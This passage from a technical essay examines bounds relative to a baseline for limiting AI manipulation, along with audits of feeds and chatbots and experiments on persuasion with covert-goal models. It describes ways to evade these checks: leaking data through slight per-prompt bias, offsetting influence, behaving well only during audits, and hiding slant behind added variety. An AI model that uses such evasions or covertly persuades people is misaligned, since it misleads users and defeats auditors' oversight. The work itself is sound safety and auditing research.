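The composition theorems allow later messages to depend on earlier ones, provided each message satisfies its bound for every possible history. In a conversation, the human model h also generates the user's replies. The guarantee for the whole conversation then compares the same person talking with M throughout and with B throughout.

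The easiest way to check a conversation is to restart the baseline at each turn. The evaluator gives B the conversation so far and compares its probabilities for the next reply with M's. But as with any stepwise baseline, the history already contains M's earlier influence. Suppose M persuades a patient early on that their doctor is lying. When the patient proposes to stop treatment ten turns later, B may agree because it is given the same conversation, in which case the comparison at that turn would not reveal M's earlier influence.

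Researchers found the same problem with simulated agents. In an example from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt. By the time the vase falls off and breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The proposed solution is to simulate the future after the agent's action and after the baseline action, with the agent doing nothing further. For a chatbot, B would continue the conversation once after M's reply and once after its own, and the evaluator would compare the results. The same person can't have both conversations from the same starting point, so this requires simulated users or two groups of people.

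*Ψ-Bench* (2026) gives some evidence that influence builds up over a conversation. In its six-turn experiment with five models, a judge model scored each conversation after every turn. Stronger models kept becoming more persuasive, while weaker ones levelled off earlier. Scores from a judge model are only indirect evidence about people, but they suggest that checks on single turns may miss more of a model's influence as models improve.

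Running B from the first message includes these delayed effects, but the two conversations may soon have little in common, because one different question from the chatbot can lead the user to a new topic. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* describes this difficulty for agents in environments where small actions have large consequences. A strong penalty for departing from the baseline stops the agent from acting at all, while a weak one may not prevent harmful effects among the many ordinary changes.

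A whole-conversation baseline also makes offsetting possible again. A chatbot that has persuaded a patient to keep taking a useful medicine could get closer to the baseline by then encouraging them to stop.

Restarting the baseline every ten messages would be a compromise, but *Low impact agency* notes that the system can still undo its work within a fixed window and that the comparison misses effects that appear later. A developer can instead enforce the bound on each turn and add the per-turn bounds to get a valid limit for the whole conversation. This avoids matching two diverging conversations, but the total soon becomes too large to be useful.

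### Many prompts and the clean room

A limit on single replies can fail completely when a user asks many questions. Aloni Cohen proves this in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* for near access-freeness, the copyright standard that compares a model with a "safe" one. In Cohen's example, the baseline only tosses coins, so it reveals nothing. A model can stay arbitrarily close to this baseline on every prompt and still let a user recover its entire training data.

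The model does this by leaking each bit of the data through a slight bias in its answers. With ε = 0.1, it can give the correct bit about 55% of the time. A user who asks the same question 1,000 times and takes the majority answer will be right more than 99.9% of the time, and can then move on to the next bit.

Repetition also worked in an experiment by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi that Cohen describes. They prompted an image model many times and kept the result closest to a protected picture. This raised the infringement rate from 0.40% to 13.64% with the picture's original caption, and from 8.52% to 77.36% with prompts optimised for the attack. They used a modified version of the protective algorithm, so the original algorithm's guarantee may not apply.

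Cohen therefore proposes comparing everything a user does with the model instead of single outputs. The idea comes from clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description without seeing the original. Cohen imagines the same person, with the same outside knowledge, using a model trained without a particular work or anything derived from it. If that person would produce a copy with probability at most β in this clean room, the definition requires that they produce one with probability at most κ with the actual model. The definition covers any number of prompts and any editing afterwards.

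Cohen proves that training with differential privacy meets this definition if no protected material appears in more than one training item. When δ = 0, κ is roughly the product of e^ε, β and the number of protected works in the data. If ε is 1, β is one in a million and there are 10,000 such works, κ is about 2.7%.

A promise about manipulation can take the same form: if a person's probability of serious harm would be at most β with the baseline, it is at most κ with the deployed system. If M satisfies the original bound over the whole period of use, this promise follows with κ = e^ε·β + δ. The promise is weaker than the original bound and doesn't limit good outcomes, so it may leave M more room to be useful. But it requires a definition of serious harm. If it covers every possible reader, it still requires overlap, because the museum arsonist is safe with a baseline that outputs "5 p.m."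 but not with a system that outputs "five".

This promise doesn't protect people whose risk under the baseline exceeds β. They may include anyone who keeps regenerating a reply until the chatbot agrees with them. If B endorses stopping a medicine in 1% of its replies, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one endorsement. The original bound would at least limit how much M could add to that risk.

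It is also hard to know who the guarantee covers. Cohen concedes that nobody, including the user, can check whether the user would have avoided copying in the clean room, but believes that careful people can keep the probability of copying low. This is less reassuring for manipulation, which may work by making people less careful.

The promise also excuses harm that the baseline would have caused. Cohen reports that Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object to near access-freeness on legal grounds, because someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Similarly, a company whose chatbot talks someone out of their savings is to blame even if another chatbot would have done the same.

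For copyright, Cohen suggests making the provider pay if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, since experts can check how often it appeared. A chatbot provider could likewise be liable whenever its records show that it exceeded a user's influence budget. A court would not have to decide what the user would have done otherwise, but people harmed within the budget would receive nothing under this rule.

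### Effects on a whole population

With δ of one in a million, a provider that sends a billion messages could send about a thousand unrestricted ones. Vadhan requires δ to be negligible, and what counts as negligible here depends on how many messages the provider sends. To keep the chance that any of the billion messages is unrestricted below 1%, δ would have to be about 10^−11.

A small ε doesn't prevent large collective effects either. Suppose a million people vote in a referendum, and each independently votes "yes" with probability 49.9% after reading B's messages. The expected number of "yes" votes is 499,000, with a standard deviation of 500, so "yes" wins with a probability of about 2.3%. If M's messages raise each person's probability to 50.1%, "yes" wins with a probability of about 97.7%. Each person's probability of voting either way changes by a factor of only about 1.004, so every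 voter's choice satisfies the two-sided bound with ε of about 0.004.

Real votes are less predictable because the same events influence many people at once, so a shift of this size would usually change the odds less. It would still favour one side in every close vote.

We can describe this as composition by treating the electorate as one human model that reads a million messages. With ε = 0.004 per message, the total is 4,000 under basic composition and about 37 under advanced composition, so the bound places no useful limit on who wins. To keep the probability of either result within a factor of 2, apart from an added failure probability of one in a million, ε would have to be about 0.00013 per message, which would make M almost identical to B.

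Differential privacy also allows large collective effects, such as the link between smoking and cancer. Studies in privacy research are usually meant to find such population-wide patterns, but in an election, a population-wide effect may be the harm that the guarantee should prevent.

Small influences matter most when they point in the same direction. If M pushed half the voters towards "yes" and half towards "no", the effects would largely cancel, but a system with a political aim has no reason to split its influence this way.

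Separate budgets for each user also fail when people combine what they receive. Vijayavallabh considers users who pool their transcripts to reconstruct a protected passage, with help from the program that selects the replies. Preventing this would require limiting the whole service to 38 replies when the program chooses among 64 drafts, "a cap few public services would accept". Voters also combine what they read when they discuss an election.

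A provider could spend none of its budget on questions related to an election by sending everyone the baseline's replies. It could then depart from B only on questions about cooking or a personal illness, where small shifts are less likely to change a shared result. But the choice of baseline would matter even more. If B moved each voter from 49.9% to 50.1%, it could change the result of the same referendum even though the deployed system complied with ε = 0.

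## Testing whether a system complies

A company can state any ε, so someone has to check that its system complies. An auditor can compare the messages that M and B send, or observe how people react to them. Researchers have worked out the first approach in most detail for social media, where an algorithm selects the posts that each user sees.

### Comparing feeds without observing users

Cen and Shah designed an audit for rules that require an algorithm to behave similarly for two inputs. For example, two users who differ only in sexual orientation should see similar adverts, and left-leaning and right-leaning users should see similar medical advice about COVID-19. The repaired rule for AI messages has the same structure, since its two inputs differ in the sender's aim or the reader's weaknesses but not in the facts. The auditor can use invented users and needs only black-box access, which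 means being able to run the algorithm and see its output.

The standard of similarity is decision robustness. Suppose two identical people read different feeds and then face the same choices, such as where to eat or whether to get vaccinated. The algorithm is decision-robust if, whatever the choices are, nobody could confidently tell from their decisions that the algorithm had received different inputs. The auditor doesn't have to observe any decisions, because the inputs can affect them only through the feed. The post-processing property of differential privacy rests on the same reasoning.

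To turn the idea into a statistical test, Cen and Shah assume that the algorithm draws the items in a feed independently from a probability distribution with a few unknown parameters, such as the average political slant of the posts and how much the slant varies. The auditor then tests the hypothesis that both feeds come from a distribution with the same parameters.

The test estimates the parameters as precisely as the feed allows. Cen and Shah describe this estimate as the belief of the "most gullible user", who reads and believes everything in the feed. Someone who has a fixed opinion or only skims the headlines would react less. Cen and Shah prove a version of this claim under certain conditions on how people weigh their options.

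This imaginary user is gullible but not strange. They treat the feed as evidence about the world and respond to its overall drift, whereas the museum arsonist responds to a single sentence. The audit therefore covers every decision by a certain kind of reader, and the auditor's parameters determine which kind. If the parameters describe only average slant and its spread, one ruinous post in a thousand will hardly change them.

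### A baseline the user agreed to

Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, adapted the audit to compare the platform's feed with a baseline feed of content the user has agreed to see. The default baseline is a random selection of items from the user's friends and subscriptions. On Twitter, the baseline could instead be posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. The platform's feed may also include adverts and suggested posts. The researchers wanted a standard that varies between users because, in their view, American free speech law makes a single legal definition of acceptable content unworkable.

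For each invented user, the audit has four steps:

1. The auditor runs the platform's algorithm and the baseline algorithm, which gives two feeds of m items each.
2. The auditor shuffles the two feeds, so that either may come first with probability 1/2.
3. The auditor estimates the parameters behind each feed, θ̂₁ and θ̂₂.
4. The auditor checks whether the estimates are too far apart to be a coincidence.

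The platform fails if, for any invented user,

(θ̂₁ − θ̂₂)ᵀ I (θ̂₁ − θ̂₂) > (2/m) · χ²ᵣ(1 − α).

Here I is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely a single item reveals the parameters. The auditor calculates the left side twice, estimating I once from each feed, and the platform fails if either result is too large. On the right, r is the number of parameters, and α is the chance of failing a platform whose two feeds have the same parameters. χ²ᵣ(1 − α) comes from standard statistical tables. Shuffling the feeds doesn't affect the result, since the test treats them alike, but it matches the idea of an auditor who doesn't know which feed is which.

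Suppose each post has a slant score, the scores have a known standard deviation of 1, and only their average is unknown. With 30 posts per feed and α = 0.01, the table gives 6.63, so the right-hand side is 0.44. The left-hand side is the squared difference between the two averages, so the platform fails if they differ by more than 0.67.

An auditor who tests many users has to allow a larger difference for each one to avoid false alarms. For 100 invented users and a total false alarm rate of about 1%, α must be 0.0001, which allows the averages to differ by up to 1.0.

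Cen and colleagues explain what passing the test means by imagining a parallel universe in which the same person sees the baseline feed instead of the platform's and then faces the same decisions. These can be any decisions with a finite number of options, from buying shoes to choosing a president. If the platform is decision-robust, then under mild conditions an auditor who saw the decisions from both universes could not tell with confidence 1 − α which came from the platform's feed.

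This guarantee concerns what an auditor could detect, and it allows large effects. Suppose the platform shifts the average slant by 0.5. It would still pass the above test about 74% of the time because of chance variation in the two feeds. A reader who joins a protest if the average slant of the 30 posts is above 0.25 would join with a probability of 91% after the platform's feed and 9% after the baseline. Someone who sees one decision from each universe still couldn't be 99% sure which is which. With δ = 0, the baseline-relative bound would need an ε of at least 2.4 to allow the effect on this reader alone.

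### What the audit costs the platform

Cen and colleagues define the cost of the audit as the most a platform could earn from any feed, minus the most it could earn from a feed that passes. They prove that this cost can be zero. The main condition is that some feature of the content affects how easily an auditor can estimate the other features but doesn't affect revenue. For instance, if revenue depends on the average slant of the posts but not on their spread, the platform can keep its preferred average and show a wider range of posts, which makes the average harder to estimate.

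They welcome this result because it gives platforms a reason to show people more varied content, but it also lets a platform hide a slant behind variety. The proof is less convincing for a baseline feed than for the original audit, because it adds the same variety to both feeds, and a platform can't change a baseline that the user has chosen. Their simulations, with 30 items per feed and α = 0.01, support a weaker claim. A shifted feed was more likely to pass if it had slightly more variety than the baseline, but a feed whose variety differed greatly from the baseline's tended to fail.

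Cen and colleagues also admit that a user's own baseline may be harmful. Someone who enjoys conspiracy theories will have them in their baseline feed, so a feed that stays close to that baseline will generally contain them too. They therefore recommend using the audit alongside other regulations.

A chatbot has no obvious equivalent of posts from friends, so an auditor would first have to ask users which reply policy they accept as a baseline. Chatbots are easier to audit in one respect, because an auditor can ask the same question thousands of times, whereas a feed contains a fixed number of posts. With 3,000 replies from each policy instead of 30 posts, the largest permitted difference in average slant falls from 0.67 to 0.07.

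### Auditing over time

A platform can behave well during a test and badly afterwards. In *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, Huleihel and Refael (2024) criticize earlier audits for missing this, since they treat each feed as independent of the ones before it. They also think a hypothetical most gullible user may be unrealistically gullible, which would cause too many false alarms and leave other users no room to change their opinions gradually.

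In the model, what a user sees next depends on what they see now. The auditor follows each user's actual feed and a reference feed over a period. For each user and every item, the auditor compares the probabilities of what comes next under the two feeds, then takes each user's largest difference and averages these over all users.

Averaging makes the audit less sensitive to a few unusual users, but those users may need protection the most. If one user in 1,000 gets a completely different feed and everyone else gets the reference feed, the average difference is a thousandth of its maximum. Huleihel and Refael note that their techniques can also test the most affected user instead of the average.

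The audit has two thresholds. It passes a platform whose average difference is below the lower threshold and fails one whose average difference is above the higher threshold, in both cases with a chosen probability of being right. It has no guarantee for platforms in between. The gap is necessary because no finite sample can separate a platform just below a limit from one just above it.

The amount of data required grows with the number of possible items, and the auditor has to wait until every item has appeared several times. This might be feasible for broad categories of posts, but not for the exact wording of a chatbot's replies, since a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word strings.

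### Why passing doesn't prove closeness

The audits by Cen and colleagues start from the assumption that the two feeds are the same, and they fail a platform only if the data strongly contradict it. An auditor who collects little data will therefore pass almost every platform.

Suppose B urges savers to withdraw all their money in 1% of its replies and M does so in 2%. An auditor who draws 1,000 replies from each will see about 10 such replies from B and 20 from M. A standard test with a 1% false alarm rate will miss this doubling about three times out of four.

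The remedy is to pass M only if the data rule out a large difference. The table shows roughly how many replies an auditor needs from each policy to be 95% confident that M sends a certain kind of reply no more than e^ε times as often as B. With that many replies, M has an 80% chance of passing if it is identical to B.

| How often B sends this kind of reply | ε = ln 2 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,600 | 124,000 |
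| 1 in 1,000 | 26,000 | 1.2 million |
| 1 in a million | 26 million | 1.2 billion |

A computer can generate and sort 26,000 replies, but the result applies to only one question and one kind of reply. The bound covers every set of messages, so M could pass this test and still far exceed the bound for another kind of reply that the auditor didn't think to count.

An auditor who can calculate each reply's probability under both policies can estimate δ without choosing a kind of reply to test. They draw replies from M and compute 1 − e^ε · Pr[B = t] / Pr[M = t] for each reply t, counting negative values as zero. The average estimates the hockey-stick divergence, which is the smallest δ that works for that ε. If the value is zero for all N replies, the auditor can be 95% confident that δ is below about 3/N. Showing that δ is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 replies, and showing that it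 is below one in a million takes about three million.

This calculation follows from the definition of the bound and requires more than black-box access. It also has to be redone for each new question and user. M could comply on every question the auditor asks and still break the bound on the next one.

### Measuring manipulation in people

Comparing messages can't show whether a difference matters to anyone, because two replies may share hardly any words and still have the same effect. Experiments with people can test whether the effects differ.

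In nine Google DeepMind studies, Akbulut and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, with slanted information cards on questions of public policy, finance and health. Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then turned over the cards, and the rest exchanged at least five messages with the model. Afterwards, all participants gave their opinion again and made choices they believed had real consequences. In the finance studies, for example, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a bonus on their strategy.

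The model had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one version, it was also instructed to use manipulative techniques, while in the other it was instructed not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A second AI model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the first version and 8.8% from the second.

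Despite this large gap, the two versions often had similar effects. Both changed opinions on public policy more than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. Both also outperformed the cards in finance, where the version with manipulative instructions was significantly better than the other only at strengthening opinions people already held. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in people's opinions, though this doesn't show that they caused it. An auditor therefore can't infer how much influence a system has by counting manipulative phrases.

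In the health studies, people chose between two invented food supplements, and the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen their existing preferences. The researchers suggest that safety training may have made the model less engaging on health. They also found that the cards were unusually persuasive in these studies, which may partly explain why the model looks weaker there. The health cards contained supposed focus group reviews, whereas the finance cards summarised analysts' views.

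Because the cards were slanted too, these studies measure what an AI conversation adds to one-sided reading material. No group talked with a version of the model that lacked a covert goal, so the studies don't measure the effect of the goal itself.

### How the control changes the result

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with several kinds of human persuader. Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, talked with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic. The researchers instructed the AI systems to persuade by providing information, the strategy that worked best in the 2025 study of political persuasion.

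The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. Many later returned for a second experiment after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Compared with | Extra change in opinion from talking to AI (points out of 100) |
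|---|---|
| A chat about a neutral topic | 13.9 |
| Ordinary people | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

The AI's measured influence falls by more than two thirds between the top and bottom rows, although it behaved much the same throughout. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about 90 seconds before each reply, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. A regulator who chose a skilled human with unlimited typing speed as the baseline might therefore find very little excess influence.

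The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that an AI's effects on attitudes and on actions can be uncorrelated, so an auditor who cares about actions has to measure them directly.

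The result also depends on when researchers measure it. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they found no detectable effect on a new donation.

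Changing the control can even reverse which of two AIs ranks as more influential. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people had spoken conversations with an AI about whether something had gone too far or not far enough, and gave their opinion on a scale from −5 to 5. Compared with the control group, an AI that argued "not far enough" moved opinion by −0.96 and one that argued "too far" moved it by 0.38, so the first had the larger effect. But an AI that argued for neither side also moved opinion by −0.37. With that AI as the baseline, the effects become −0.59 and 0.75, and the second AI is more influential.

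An AI message's measured influence can almost disappear if the baseline message provides the same evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied AI conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories. A version that provided relevant facts and counterarguments, but had no instruction to persuade, reduced belief by 11.6 points, which differed from the persuasive version's effect by only about half a point. The persuasive AI therefore had a large influence compared with no conversation, but almost none compared with an AI that had the same evidence and no persuasive aim.

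*Just the Facts* also does not treat a failure to find a difference as proof of similarity. It reports that the data were about nine times as likely if the two versions had equal effects as under the alternative it tested, and it gives a 95% range for the difference of −3.7 to 4.9 points. An auditor could conclude that the average effects differ by less than 5 points, but not that they differ by less than 1.

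The right control depends on the purpose of the test. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people, and found the models more persuasive. That comparison suits someone judging whether campaigns will switch to AI. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the social effect of persuasive AI depends on what it displaces, because much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading too.

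### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Most of these experiments put people in a conversation they might never have had otherwise. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used the same chatbot without the covert persuasion. The third did too, and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

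Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. A few days earlier, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, had argued that the large effects in such experiments weren't appearing in the real world.

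Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the baseline-relative bound. The unmodified chatbot serves as B and the covert persuader as M, and the comparison covers whole conversations over a long period. The result also reflects how often the topic came up, which matters for the total effect. For the same reason, it doesn't show how persuasive the covert arguments were when people encountered them.

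A shift of 1 point can also matter. In the earlier referendum example, a shift of 0.2 points was enough to change the likely winner. The covert chatbot would have affected such a vote less than this comparison suggests, because it argued against whatever each person already believed instead of always favouring one side.

The experiment was also too small to measure shifts of that size. If the three groups were equally large, chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations between any two of them, before adjusting for people's earlier views. Researchers would need about 980,000 people in each group, almost the whole electorate in the referendum example, to reliably detect a shift of 0.2 percentage points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question.

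### Why experiments can refute a bound but not certify it

An experiment can show that a system breaks the bound, because if M exceeds the limit on average across readers, it must exceed it for at least one of them. Among participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the kind of persuader. If the most successful human group is the baseline and δ is zero, ε must be at least ln(48/34), or about 0.34, leaving aside sampling error. If the least successful group is the baseline, ε must be at least ln 2.

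The bound can hold on average without holding for each person, because opposite effects can cancel. Suppose 1% of savers would be ruined by M but safe with B, another 1% would be ruined by B but safe with M, and the rest would be safe with either. In an experiment, the group that receives M and the group that receives B would both show a 1% rate of ruin, which is consistent with ε = 0. But for the savers whom M ruins, it raises the probability of ruin from 0 to 1, which no finite ε allows.

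Researchers can't find these people by comparing each person's two outcomes, because nobody receives both messages under the same conditions. Splitting the sample into subgroups only replaces one average with several. Hackenburg and colleagues found a significant advantage for AI in 45 of 49 subgroups, but each subgroup still contained many different people.

Rare outcomes are also hard to test for. Suppose 3,000 people talk with M and none comes to serious harm. If the true rate of harm were 0.1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, so the experiment can't confidently rule out rates up to about 0.1%. In a service with 100 million users, a rate of 0.1% would mean serious harm to 100,000 people.

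The ratio is even harder to establish. If 3,000 people talk with B and none comes to harm either, B's true rate of harm could be zero. Harm could then be any number of times more likely under M, so the test can't establish a finite ε unless δ is at least about 0.1%. Establishing a δ of one in a million for this single outcome would take about three million people without one case of harm.

Researchers also can't ethically try to cause the outcomes that matter most, so Akbulut and colleagues used small sums of money and invented supplements. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their participants chose to take part, and that people who would avoid such conversations may respond differently. Someone in a mental health crisis is unlikely to be in either sample.

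A developer can avoid some of these statistical limits by building the bound into the system. Choosing among 12 drafts from B, for example, guarantees the one-sided bound with ε = ln 12 for every reader. An auditor then has to check the code and the records to confirm that the deployed system draws its drafts from B and never chooses among more than 12.
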